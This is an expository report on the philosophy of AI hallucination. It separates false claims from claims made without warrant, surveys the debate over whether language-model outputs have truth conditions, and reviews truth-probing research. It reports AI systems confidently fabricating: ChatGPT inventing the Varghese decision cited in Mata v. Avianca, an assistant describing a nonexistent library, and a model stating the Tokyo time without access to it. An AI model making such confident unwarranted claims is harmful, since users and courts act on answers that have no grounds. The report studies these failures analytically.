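# AI-generated claims that look like knowledge but lack warrant, and how they differ from false claims

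## What is the difference between a false claim and a claim without warrant?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often have good grounds for what they state. Sometimes, though, they make a claim just as fluently and confidently without evidence or a reliable method to support it. Such a claim lacks warrant, but it may still be true, just as a claim backed by excellent evidence may be false. Computer scientists usually discuss both faults under the word "hallucination", and they disagree about which of the two it names. Some philosophers doubt that a model's sentences can be true or false at all.

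### Propositions, truth conditions and assertion

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Propositions* defines propositions as the things that different people can believe or doubt in common, and as the primary bearers of truth and falsity. The same sentence can express different propositions. In the entry's example, Smith looks out of a window in London and thinks "it is raining". Ramirez wakes up in Madrid and also thinks "it is raining", because he trusts yesterday's forecast and hasn't yet seen that it is sunny. Only Smith is right, so they believe different propositions. The proposition expressed by "Your package arrives on Tuesday" likewise depends on the reader, the package and the week.

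The truth conditions of a sentence are how the world would have to be for the sentence to be true. In this case, a particular package would have to reach a particular address on a particular day. The sentence's truth value is true or false, depending on whether the world is that way. Someone can understand the truth conditions without knowing the truth value. A customer who reads the sentence on Sunday understands what would make it true but has to wait two days to find out whether it is. Philosophers define propositions in several ways, but Engel (1998) notes in *Propositions, sentences and statements* that every definition must leave them capable of being true or false.

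The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Assertion* describes assertion as the act of claiming that something is the case, and credits the logician Gottlob Frege and the philosopher C. S. Peirce with separating that act from its content. For example, a speaker can ask "Does my package arrive on Tuesday?" or say "If the package arrives on Tuesday, somebody should be at home" without claiming that the package will arrive on Tuesday. On an influential view, which Marsili (2024) tries to make precise in *The definition of assertion*, a speaker who asserts something also commits to its truth, and others can hold the speaker to that commitment.

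*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a preprint about confident fabrication, considers only how a model's output functions, leaving aside whether a machine can commit itself to anything. If the output functions as a claim to knowledge, one can ask what grounds the system had for it without settling whether the system has beliefs or intentions.

### How a prompt becomes a sentence

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple computing units with numerical weights on the connections between them. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how it generates text. The system splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For any sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability of each possible next token, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). Given "To be or not to", it might give "be" the highest probability. The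 system adds a likely token to the sequence and repeats the process with the longer sequence until the answer is complete.

Developers set a model's weights in two stages. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights on a vast body of text, often trillions of words, until the network predicts text well. The network can then continue text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. During posttraining, developers train it further on example conversations and on people's rankings of competing answers, which makes it usable as an assistant.

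Suppose a customer types "When will my package arrive?" and the assistant has so far written "Your package arrives on". The network now computes a probability for every weekday. If the developers have connected the assistant to the carrier's database, the tracking record is part of the input text, and the word "Tuesday" in the record can raise the probability of "Tuesday" in the answer. Without the record, the network still gives one weekday the highest probability, based on how such sentences usually continue. The assistant can therefore write "Your package arrives on Tuesday" with or without the record.

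A model may have grounds for a claim even when nobody has given it a document. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy," the inference that because developers trained a network to predict tokens, it can do nothing else. A network may well be a dependable source by itself for a fact that recurs throughout its training text, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but the delivery date of one customer's package is not such a fact.

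### The package and its four boxes

Warrant is the evidence or reliable method that entitles someone to present a claim as known. In DeVilling's example, a model makes an unjustified assertion when it outputs "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data.

On a Sunday, an assistant answers, "Your package arrives on Tuesday." In one case, it has looked up the carrier's record, which shows that the package has reached the regional depot and is due on Tuesday, and this carrier usually keeps to its dates. In the other case, the assistant has no connection to the carrier. In both cases, the package may or may not arrive on Tuesday.

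| | The package arrives on Tuesday | The package does not arrive on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer rests on tracking data** | Warranted and true | Warranted but false |
| **The assistant has no tracking data** | Lucky truth | Unwarranted and false |

If the assistant has the record and the package arrives on Tuesday, its answer is true and warranted. If the van breaks down that morning, the answer is false, but a careful clerk with the same record would have told the customer the same thing. If the assistant doesn't have the record and the package still arrives on Tuesday, the answer is true by coincidence, and the customer has no better reason than before to rely on the assistant next time. If the package arrives on Thursday instead, the answer is both false and unwarranted, which is probably what most people mean when they complain that chatbots make things up.

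A fact-checker who visits the doorstep on Tuesday evening can see whether the package is there, which shows which column of the table the claim belongs in, but not which row. The fact-checker would pass a claim that was true by luck and fail a false one that rested on good evidence. To find the row, somebody would have to look at the assistant's logs and see whether it queried the carrier and what came back. They could do so on Sunday, two days before the delivery can be checked.

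Counting correct answers does not measure warrant. Suppose a carrier delivers five days a week, and an assistant without data picks one of those days at random for a package due that week. About a fifth of its answers will be correct, but they will have no more warrant than the wrong ones.

An assistant can have access to the right data and still make a claim without warrant. For example, it could have the delivery record in its input but output "Tuesday" for reasons unrelated to that record. Evidence can also be weak rather than absent. DeVilling's opening example is an answer that promises delivery within three to five business days based on typical shipping times. DeVilling classes it as fabricated because the model has no access to a shipping database. That seems too harsh, because typical shipping times are evidence about an ordinary package, and the answer is explicitly based on them.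 They give some warrant for a range of days, but hardly any for a specific day such as Tuesday.

### Two senses of "warrant"

The "warranted but false" box depends on what "warrant" means, and philosophers have used the word in two ways. Ryan (1996), in *Does Warrant Entail Truth?*, describes the older meaning as something like "justified to the degree required for knowledge". The newer one comes from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who asked what a true belief needs, besides truth, to be knowledge. For example, a born pessimist who expects the stock market to plunge tomorrow, on no evidence, does not know that it will, even if it does. In *Warrant: The Sober Truth*, Plantinga uses "warrant" for the quality that, in sufficient degree, separates knowledge from mere true belief. He proposes, roughly, that a belief has warrant when properly working faculties produced it, in surroundings that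 suit them and according to a design that successfully aims at truth.

Merricks (1995), in *Warrant Entails Truth*, argues that no false belief can have warrant in Plantinga's sense. Suppose someone has a warranted but false belief that Jones owns a Ford Escort, and infers that Jones owns a car. Such inferences ordinarily preserve knowledge, so the conclusion should also be warranted. Suppose also that Jones, unknown to anyone involved, has just inherited a Honda. The belief that Jones owns a car is now both warranted and true, which makes it knowledge by Plantinga's definition. Yet it is true only by accident, and nobody would call it knowledge. Merricks blames the initial assumption that a false belief could have warrant. If Merricks is right, the "warranted but false" box is empty, and if the van broke down, the tracking record never gave the answer warrant.

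Ryan replied that Merricks had not established the conclusion. Howard-Snyder, Howard-Snyder and Feit (2003) respond with an example in *Infallibilism and Gettier's Legacy*. Visitors to a zoo see a striped animal in the zebra enclosure and believe that it is a zebra. The keeper has accidentally poisoned the only zebra and replaced it with a painted mule. The visitors' belief is false, but if it had been true, it would have been true in the ordinary way, with a real zebra in front of them. Howard-Snyder and colleagues propose that a warranted belief must not be one that would be true only by accident if it were true. A false belief can meet that condition, and they see no reason why it could not meet the other conditions for warrant.

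*Warrant Does Entail Truth* (Moon, 2012) rejects this argument. When there is a real zebra, the zebra causes the belief, and warrant might require that a belief be caused by the fact it is about. So the example does not establish that truth is the only thing the visitors' belief lacks. Plantinga, like Merricks and Moon, ended up holding that warrant entails truth. He added a condition that rules out misleading surroundings and so keeps any false belief from having enough warrant for knowledge.

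The dispute is about the newer sense of "warrant". From here on, this report uses the older sense, which suits claims that people have to act on before anyone can check them. In that sense, the claim about the delayed package is clearly warranted but false. The drawback of this choice is that a claim can be both warranted and true and may still fall short of knowledge, as in the cases that Edmund Gettier made famous.

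### Three defects that are easy to confuse

Someone who calls a chatbot's answer empty may mean that the sentence has no truth conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but it is hard to say what would make it true. No evidence could support such a sentence. Some theorists make this complaint about everything a language model produces. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, cited by Millière and Buckner, argued in 2020 that a system with access to text alone cannot produce genuinely meaningful output. Their opponents reply that a model's words can inherit their reference (the relation between a word and what it stands for) from the people who wrote the training text.

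A different complaint about a claim is that its truth conditions are unclear. "Your package arrives soon" is true if the package comes within the hour and false if it comes next year, but there is no exact point between them where it becomes false. Sentences about invented things are unclear for another reason. DeVilling describes asking a coding assistant for help with "FastJSON", a library that does not exist. The assistant produced plausible code and added that the library was significantly faster than the standard module. The meaning of "faster" is clear enough, but one of the two things being compared does not exist. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) meet the same difficulty in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* with Freedonia, a country from a Marx Brothers film. They score the claim that its capital is Freedstadt as false, and the claim that it has two million inhabitants as unknown.

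In other cases, the sentence expresses a clear proposition, but the system had no grounds for it. DeVilling records a commercial model that gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM, then apologized and withdrew the answer when the user pointed out that it had no real-time access. The answer could have been checked against any clock in Tokyo. The package without tracking data is another example.

These defects need different fixes. Rewording can make a vague claim precise, and a search can show that a library does not exist, but rewording cannot supply a missing tracking record. A claim can also have more than one defect, as when an assistant describes an invented library and the description is both false and groundless.

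### What "hallucination" names

Liu and colleagues trace how the meaning of "hallucination" changed. Researchers in machine translation first used it for output unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. As models became more capable, the word increasingly came to mean factual error. Liu and colleagues give an example in which these meanings conflict. A model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies general question answering might not, because it is true.

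Researchers still use "hallucination" for both ungrounded claims and false ones, sometimes within one document. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) defines it as fluent text that lacks grounding in factual or accurate information, and shortly afterwards as factually incorrect or misleading content. Another survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), uses the word for information that is "not fully grounded or verifiable", but also gives other researchers' definition of it as plausible yet non-factual content. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about pictures, annotators had to mark text as hallucinated if it was inaccurate or more specific than the image justified. By that rule, "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination when the picture shows a generic tropical beach, even if the picture was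 taken in Thailand.

In the package example, where the tracking record is the source, a definition based on lack of support covers the lower row of the table, and one based on falsehood covers the right-hand column. Both cover the claim that is unsupported and false. They disagree about the lucky truth, which is unsupported, and about the claim that the record supported but that turned out false because the van broke down.

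Recent proposals mostly define hallucinations as false claims. Liu and colleagues count only claims that are false according to a reference that the evaluator must specify, and treat claims of unknown status separately. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, likewise defines hallucinations as inaccurate outputs that appear plausible, but classes them as misinformation, meaning content that contradicts the best available evidence. But a false claim can agree with the best available evidence, as "Tuesday" did on Sunday.

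In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident incorrect answers, so that "I don't know" never counts as one. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. The proposal would make the term clearer, but it would also exclude every correct answer, including those the model got right only by luck.

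The choice of definition can change a measurement drastically. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) gathered 900 answers from three small models to questions with short reference answers. A human annotator marked an answer as hallucinated if it contradicted the reference or contained an untrue specific claim. Larger and smaller language models then labelled the same answers under different instructions. One instruction used a criterion of support, which an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not establish. Another used the human annotator's criterion. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference fails the support criterion but passes the annotator's.

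Under the support instruction, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the human annotator had passed. Under the other instruction, it flagged only 40. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28 under the support instruction and 24 under the other, so the two models evidently interpreted the same wording about support differently.

Neither instruction measures warrant. A reference answer a few words long contains only what the test's makers wrote down, and a true detail outside it could be something the model reliably gets right or a lucky guess.

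## Do a language model's sentences have truth conditions at all?

Calling the assistant's answer about the package false assumes that the answer makes a claim about a package. Some philosophers and linguists think it does not. In their view, "Your package arrives on Tuesday" on a chatbot's screen is like a pattern in the sand that happens to look like English. Readers can interpret it, but it has no truth conditions of its own.

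### The octopus and the coconut

The current dispute started with a thought experiment by Bender and Koller (2020), summarised in Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025). A superintelligent octopus learns English by eavesdropping on people who live on land. Eventually it can imitate their use of the word "coconut" perfectly. But it has never been on land and cannot connect the word with coconuts, so Bender and Koller conclude that it does not know what "coconut" means. They think the same is true of a language model, which learns only from text.

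Bender and Koller's argument is about what a system can learn. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) point out in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that Bender and Koller did not directly consider whether such a system could produce meaningful sentences. If a person reads aloud a sentence in a language they don't understand, the sentence may still be true. Showing that a model's sentences are meaningless requires a further argument about what gives a sentence its meaning.

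### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, supply one. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What an expression literally means on a particular occasion depends on the speaker's intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models do not have attitudes of the right kind.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

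To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that a woman called Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The sentence can express two propositions, one about a flying mammal and one about a piece of sports equipment. Which one Sita has expressed seems to depend on what she intended. Suppose she believes that the thing in the window is a flying mammal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to be talking about that. They expect most people to judge that what she said was still false. If so, her intention determines what she said, even when her listeners could only reasonably interpret her as talking about the cricket bat.

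Their second example is "Malik is quite tall." Malik, a five-year-old boy whom Sita babysits, is 130 centimetres tall, when the average for his age is between 102 and 109. The sentence is true if it compares Malik with other five-year-old boys and false if it compares him with people in general. Sita's intention again determines which comparison applies. When a model outputs the same sentence, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue, nothing determines the comparison unless the output is "piggy-backing" on something in the user's prompt. They find the same problem with pronouns, words such as "all" and "might", and many other expressions whose contribution varies from one occasion to another.

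Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even words that are neither ambiguous nor sensitive to context need a speaker who is using them as words of a particular language. Any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Conventions give the string a meaning in each language, but something has to determine which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" concerns footwear in Canadian English and may concern the back of a car in British English. The speaker need not think about this consciously. It is enough that she has a concept of, say, the flying mammal, and that a thought containing this concept explains why she said "bat".

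The second premise rests on how language models work. Engineers have trained the same kind of network on images, brain scans and protein structures. In each case the network receives only numerical codes, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye see no way for it to register that some of these codes stand for words. They also compare a model with Sita, a person giving directions from Jackson Heights to New York University. She understands the question, remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street, and answers because she believes this. A model instead picks among likely tokens with some randomness, so it can give inconsistent answers to the same question.

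One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for the second premise is mistaken, or at least out of date. A network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and they write that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat is under discussion. That is true only of the first step. As Millière and Buckner explain, a modern network then revises each vector layer by layer, using a mechanism called attention to mix in information from the surrounding tokens. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, similarly notes that older systems gave "bank" one fixed vector for both rivers and finance, while newer ones adjust the vector to the text around it. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss "Kim won't eat the kiwi", which could be about a fruit or a bird, and cite work on the language model BERT in which the vectors for an ambiguous word formed a separate cluster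 for each sense.

So a network can distinguish the two senses of "bat" without anything we would call an intention. This doesn't refute the second premise, because two clusters of numbers are not yet about animals or sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that the clusters can also be interpreted in endlessly many ways. But their argument then depends less on ambiguity than on the octopus's problem of how anything inside the system comes to be about the world outside it.

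### How people could learn from meaningless text

Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not deny that people learn things from chatbots. They imagine an ant whose trail in the sand by chance spells "A bat is stuck in the window." A reader, Sita, may take it as a sentence even if she knows an ant made it. In effect she pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it, though she would admit, if asked, that the trail itself means nothing. They call the result ersatz meaning, and they think readers give it to everything a language model produces.

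Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model outputs that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On this account, nothing determines whether "bat" here means the animal or the sports equipment. The user takes it to mean the animal because only that reading is relevant to the question, and the other would be obviously false and teach them nothing. The user picks the interpretation that seems likely to give them the most true beliefs, and may gain knowledge as a result.

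Hattiangadi and Schoubye acknowledge a drawback of this view. If a model asserts nothing, its output is not testimony, and nobody can come to know something by taking the model's word for it. They leave open how else people might gain knowledge from the text. One possibility is that people learn from it as they learn from a thermometer, without supposing that it told them anything. People trust a thermometer because they have reason to think that it tracks the temperature. Similarly, the user's knowledge about bats would have to depend on the model reliably producing strings that are true when people read them in the natural way.

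### Reference through a history of use

Mandelkern and Linzen also begin with ants, but they contrast the ants with a student. Ants in the sand happen to form the pattern "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. It was Kurt Gödel who proved this, so Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing.

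Luke's knowledge of Peano cannot explain the difference. He learned the name from a short article consisting only of this one false sentence. Apart from trivialities, everything he believes about Peano fits Gödel better. Yet his word "Peano" refers to Peano, because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. According to externalism, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In Putnam's best-known example, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone there or on Earth knows chemistry, people on both planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water", but they are referring to different liquids.

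If externalism is right, the octopus's isolation from coconuts matters much less than it seemed to. A model's training text consists of words that people have used to refer to things, not bare shapes, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for the model's own words to refer, even if the model has no access to it. But a word inherits its reference only within a community of speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model belongs to one, and whether membership requires an intention to use words as others do, perhaps a very slight one like a small child's.

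Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the chain of reference breaks when text enters a language model, because the model cannot have even the minimal intention that Kripke requires. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. A man who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor when he uses it for the animal.

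Koch replies that a language model can meet the purpose of Kripke's intention requirement without having intentions. In Kripke's account, people first fix the reference of a name, for example when parents name a baby, and then pass the name on from speaker to speaker. Koch concedes that a model cannot point at a baby, but argues that it only needs to receive names that already refer. Kripke's requirement guarantees continuity between earlier and later uses of a name, and excludes cases like the aardvark. People guarantee continuity by forming an intention when they first learn a name. After that, Koch argues, they use it more or less automatically, and it goes on referring as long as they don't decide to use it differently. In a language model, the training process replaces the first intention, because developers build the system to use words as its training texts use them. A system without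 intentions also cannot decide to use a name differently, so cases like the aardvark do not arise.

Two critics dispute the claim that models use words "in just the same way" as their training texts. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, observes that some of those texts record people describing a red beach ball in front of them, or apologising, and that a model can do neither in the way people do. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* agrees that chatbots produce true and false sentences, but objects that training uses texts only as data about word sequences. Someone who counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books does not thereby join the philosophers' conversation.

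The first objection shows that Koch overstated the point, but a word can keep its reference without everything else staying the same. A blind person's "red", for example, still refers to red. The analogy with counting is also weaker than it looks. The number of times "and" appears in a set of books doesn't depend on what the books are about, whereas a model puts "Peano" next to "arithmetic" and "Italian" because people have used the name for an Italian who worked on arithmetic.

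Names shared by many people raise another difficulty. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a system's word can denote the dominant source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the dominant source for "Muhammad" might be a famous boxer. On this proposal, they say, a chatbot telling some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. Green's answer to a similar worry seems right. If the training text used "Aristotle" for both a philosopher and a shipping magnate, the name is ambiguous, as it is for people, and the rest of the sentence usually shows which one is meant. Where it doesn't, there may be no fact about which one is meant, as sometimes happens with human speakers.

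Hattiangadi and Schoubye direct one more argument against inherited meaning at Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who compare a language model with a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the machine intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree, but say this is only because the copier preserves what Carson wrote. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar and word patterns as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would have exactly the same weights as one trained on ours, so the model is sensitive to patterns of words and not to their meaning.

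An externalist can accept all of that. The two models are like the people on Putnam's two planets, who are alike inside but use the word "water" to refer to different things. The example shows that the weights alone do not fix meaning, but externalists never claimed that they do. It does count against the idea that a model preserves meaning by detecting it.

### Meaning from designers, lineages and grammar

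*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's sentences can get truth values from its developers' intentions, even if the model has none of its own. When a thermostat displays "The temperature is 70.3 F", the display is true or false because somebody designed the device to state the temperature. In another example, a father and son who are both called Samuel share an email account, and their bank's computer sends messages addressed to "Samuel". Each message refers to one of them in particular, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. On this account, ChatGPT's sentences have truth values because its developers designed it to produce true and relevant ones. An identical system that came together by accident, without designers or human texts, would produce only meaningless marks.

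However, a general purpose settles few particular meanings. The thermostat's designer decided what its display would mean, and each Samuel meant himself when he filled in the bank's form. But no developer decided what "bat" would mean in tomorrow's answer, and the aim that answers should be true doesn't choose between the two readings. The essay has to rely on patterns of use in the training texts for that, which brings its position closer to Koch's than it acknowledges. It also supports its account of training partly with ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works. These are poor evidence because they reproduce public documents and do not come from introspection, as ChatGPT itself stated in reply to a further question.

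Grindrod's account does not rely on a model's designers. Grindrod thinks philosophers have asked whether models satisfy theories of how thoughts get their content, when they should have asked about theories of how words get theirs. Grindrod agrees with the sceptics that next-token prediction alone probably does not give a system thoughts about the world. But a speaker relies on a language that already exists, which makes meaningful speech easier to achieve than meaningful thought.

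Grindrod applies two such theories. The first comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished between producers and consumers of a name. Producers can recognise the name's bearer and add new information from their own dealings with it. Consumers only draw on information already in circulation. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and nobody thinks this stops them from talking about Aristotle. A language model would be a consumer of every name it uses. This is a partial concession to Bender and Koller, because the practice of using a name still depends on people who have contact with the world.

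In the second theory, Ruth Millikan explains a word's meaning by its lineage. People keep reproducing a word because it serves some function between speakers and hearers, and each new use inherits that function, whatever is going on in the speaker's mind. The ant's trail has no such lineage, but Grindrod argues that a model's "bat" does, because the model produces the word as a result of analysing where and why people have used it.

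Evans, however, thought that a speaker must also intend to take part in the practice, mainly because something has to determine which of a word's meanings applies. Grindrod drops this requirement and hopes that other facts, such as how the conversation continues, can determine the meaning instead. Grindrod admits that this account is unfinished for words like "that". The usual alternatives to a speaker's intention are pointing, tone of voice and what both parties can see, and a model has little or no access to any of them.

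Green thinks that all these theories are more elaborate than they need to be. J. L. Austin distinguished several acts that a speaker performs in saying something. One is the phatic act, which is uttering words *as* words of a language, in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing that it is a Swahili sentence made of a noun and a verb, without knowing that it means "the dog barks". The words still have their ordinary meaning, so a speaker can say something true without knowing what they are saying. Committing to the truth of the sentence is a further act. Since there is good evidence that language models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their standard meaning. Unlike Koch's argument, this one covers "if", "all" and "not" as well as names.

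Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably answer that a system can follow the grammatical patterns of English without speaking English, as a model trained on English* would. Green has shown that meaning does not require the speaker to understand the sentence or to want to communicate it. It is still disputed whether meaning requires the speaker to use a particular language in some sense that a machine cannot.

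### What "and" means

Another reply to Bender and Koller draws on conceptual-role theories, which hold that a word's meaning lies in the part it plays in a person's reasoning. This reply does not rely on links between words and things. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill used this idea in 2022 to argue that models can capture some meaning from text alone, since text contains a great deal of information about how words relate to one another.

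Logical words are the most favourable case. One may infer "A and B" from the two sentences A and B, and either one from "A and B". Many conceptual-role theorists hold that meaning *and* by a word is simply being disposed to use it according to these rules. On this view, a language model that follows the rules means *and* by "and".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the rules give the meaning of "and" for people and that models follow them, but they reject the conclusion. An electrical component called an AND gate has the same structure, because its output is on only when both inputs are on. But it combines voltages, so it does not express the concept of conjunction. The rules define "and" only if A and B can be true or false, and according to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a model's sentences cannot.

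That last step assumes what the main argument was supposed to establish. If "Peano" and "arithmetic" in a model's output refer to Peano and arithmetic, the sentences on either side of "and" do have truth conditions, and the comparison with an AND gate fails. So the conceptual-role reply cannot refute the sceptics on its own, but the comparison gives their conclusion no independent support.

### Propositions inside the network

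A model's sentences might have truth conditions even if nothing inside the model represents them as true or false. Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, argues that current models are like this and that it is the main reason they hallucinate. Models represent meaning at the level of tokens, whereas truth and falsity belong to whole propositions. Mácha calls this the truth representation problem. In Mácha's view, models confidently produce false claims that appear nowhere in their training text because they blend things that tend to go together, and nothing in the network marks the result as false.

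Mácha distinguishes this from the truth source problem, which is that neither training texts nor users' prompts reliably mark what is true. A model trained only on truths might still be unable to represent them as truths, and a model that could represent propositions perfectly would still need a way to identify the true ones. For the first problem, Mácha proposes building simple propositions into the network's basic vectors, in the spirit of logical atomism, the early twentieth-century view that all factual claims are made up of elementary ones.

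Researchers can test a claim like this with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from a network's internal activity. Grindrod cites probes that recovered parts of speech from BERT, although nobody had labelled these in its training text. To look for truth, researchers feed a model statements they know to be true or false, record the activity in one of its layers and train the probe to predict which statements are true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this in 2023 with short statements on topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. On topics left out of its training, the probe labelled an average of 71 to 83 per cent of statements correctly, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

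Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tested such probes on negated sentences and found that probes trained on plain statements did poorly on the same statements with a "not" added, sometimes worse than chance. If the probes had been detecting truth, their output should have flipped along with the truth value, so they were probably detecting something that merely accompanied truth in the first set of sentences. In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation. They found one direction in the space of a model's activity that separated true statements from false ones, negated or not, and another that reversed when the statement was negated. A probe trained only on plain statements does not distinguish between these directions.

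Millière and Buckner stress that a successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. To show use, researchers have to change the network's activity and see whether the output changes. For example, when researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model, it got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. In a comparable test for truth, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark got a model to treat false statements as true and true ones as false by shifting its activity along the direction they had found.

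These results count against the strongest version of Mácha's thesis, that networks contain no representation of truth at all, but are compatible with a weaker one. The experiments mostly used short, clear-cut sentences about well-known facts, where what is true is also what most careful writers would say, and a probe may not reliably distinguish the two. Labelling a finished statement is also a different task from composing one, and a network might contain a signal for truth that has little effect on what it writes. The probes have no bearing on the truth source problem.

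### If nothing was said, nothing was false

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, no output of a language model is true or false. "False claim" can then only describe a reader's interpretation of the text, which fits their description of hallucinations as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation. In the package example, the table's columns would sort the customer's reading of "Tuesday" into true and false, rather than the answer itself. The rows would stay the same, because whether the answer depended on the carrier's record is a fact about how the text was produced.

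If words inherit their reference from the people who used them before, the sentence on the screen is itself false when the package fails to arrive. This view seems better supported, at least for conversations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples get much of their force from sentences that appear without context, and they allow that a model's output may borrow from the user's prompt. The customer who asked "When will my package arrive?" had a particular package in mind and was writing in English, so the meaning of the reply depends little on whether the assistant has intentions. The view is less secure for sentences that a model produces without such a question, and for names that never had a bearer, because those names have no history of reference to inherit.

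The sentence is also false on Green's account, but it doesn't follow that anyone has asserted it, so the customer may have a false sentence that no one is answerable for. Mácha also counts hallucinations as false statements and attributes the fault to the network that produced them. But without the carrier's record, even a repaired network would have no basis for producing "Tuesday" rather than "Thursday".

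## What does a claim about an invented source or person say?

Suppose a model's sentence means what it would mean if a person had written it. The meaning of "Your package arrives on Tuesday" is then clear, because the package exists. The meaning is less clear when the model has made up the sentence's subject, because the invented name refers to nothing that the sentence could be true or false about. Yet people understand such sentences easily and sometimes act on them.

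### A decision that no court made

In 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador in August 2019. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue, and Mata sued about five months late. But Avianca had been bankrupt for part of that time, and in American law a bankruptcy petition automatically suspends lawsuits against the debtor. Mata's lawyers argued that this suspension also paused the two-year deadline.

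In the brief *Affirmation in Opposition*, LoDuca (2023) made this argument and told the court that the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court had accepted it in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, quoting a long passage from the decision. LoDuca's colleague Steven Schwartz had written the brief using ChatGPT, which had invented the decision.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm and described the text that ChatGPT produced. The text starts with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then switches to Anish Varghese, who lost his seat on an overbooked flight from Bangkok. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that nobody named Varghese had been a party to a case there since electronic filing began in 2010.

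### Russell, Strawson, free logic and Meinong

Take the sentence "In *Varghese*, the court held that the bankruptcy paused the deadline." Bertrand Russell's theory of descriptions, which Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, applies to language models, makes it false. Russell's own example was "The present King of France is bald", which he analysed as a claim that there is exactly one present King of France and that he is bald. Let V stand for "is the Eleventh Circuit's 2019 decision in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*" and H for "holds that the bankruptcy paused the deadline". The sentence then becomes:

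∃x (Vx ∧ ∀y (Vy → y = x) ∧ Hx)

In words, exactly one thing is V, and it is H. Nothing is V, so the sentence is false. The analysis also explains why "The court in *Varghese* did not hold that" is ambiguous. It is true if it means that no such decision with that holding exists, and false if it means that such a decision exists and held something else.

One objection, from Kripke's account of reference, is that names are not abbreviated descriptions. It has more force for invented people than for legal citations, which identify a decision by court, year, volume and page, and so work much like descriptions. Suppose an airline once refused a seat in Bangkok to a real man named Anish Varghese. On Russell's analysis, ChatGPT's sentence about its invented Varghese could then be true by coincidence. On Kripke's account, the name in that sentence still refers to nobody, because no chain of use connects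 it to the real man.

P. F. Strawson objected in *On Referring* (1950) that someone who talks about the King of France presupposes, but does not assert, that there is one. If the presupposition fails, the question of whether the statement is true or false does not arise. Gottlob Frege had held a similar view. As Schüle explains, Frege thought that a sentence about Odysseus has a sense, which any competent reader can grasp, but may have no truth value.

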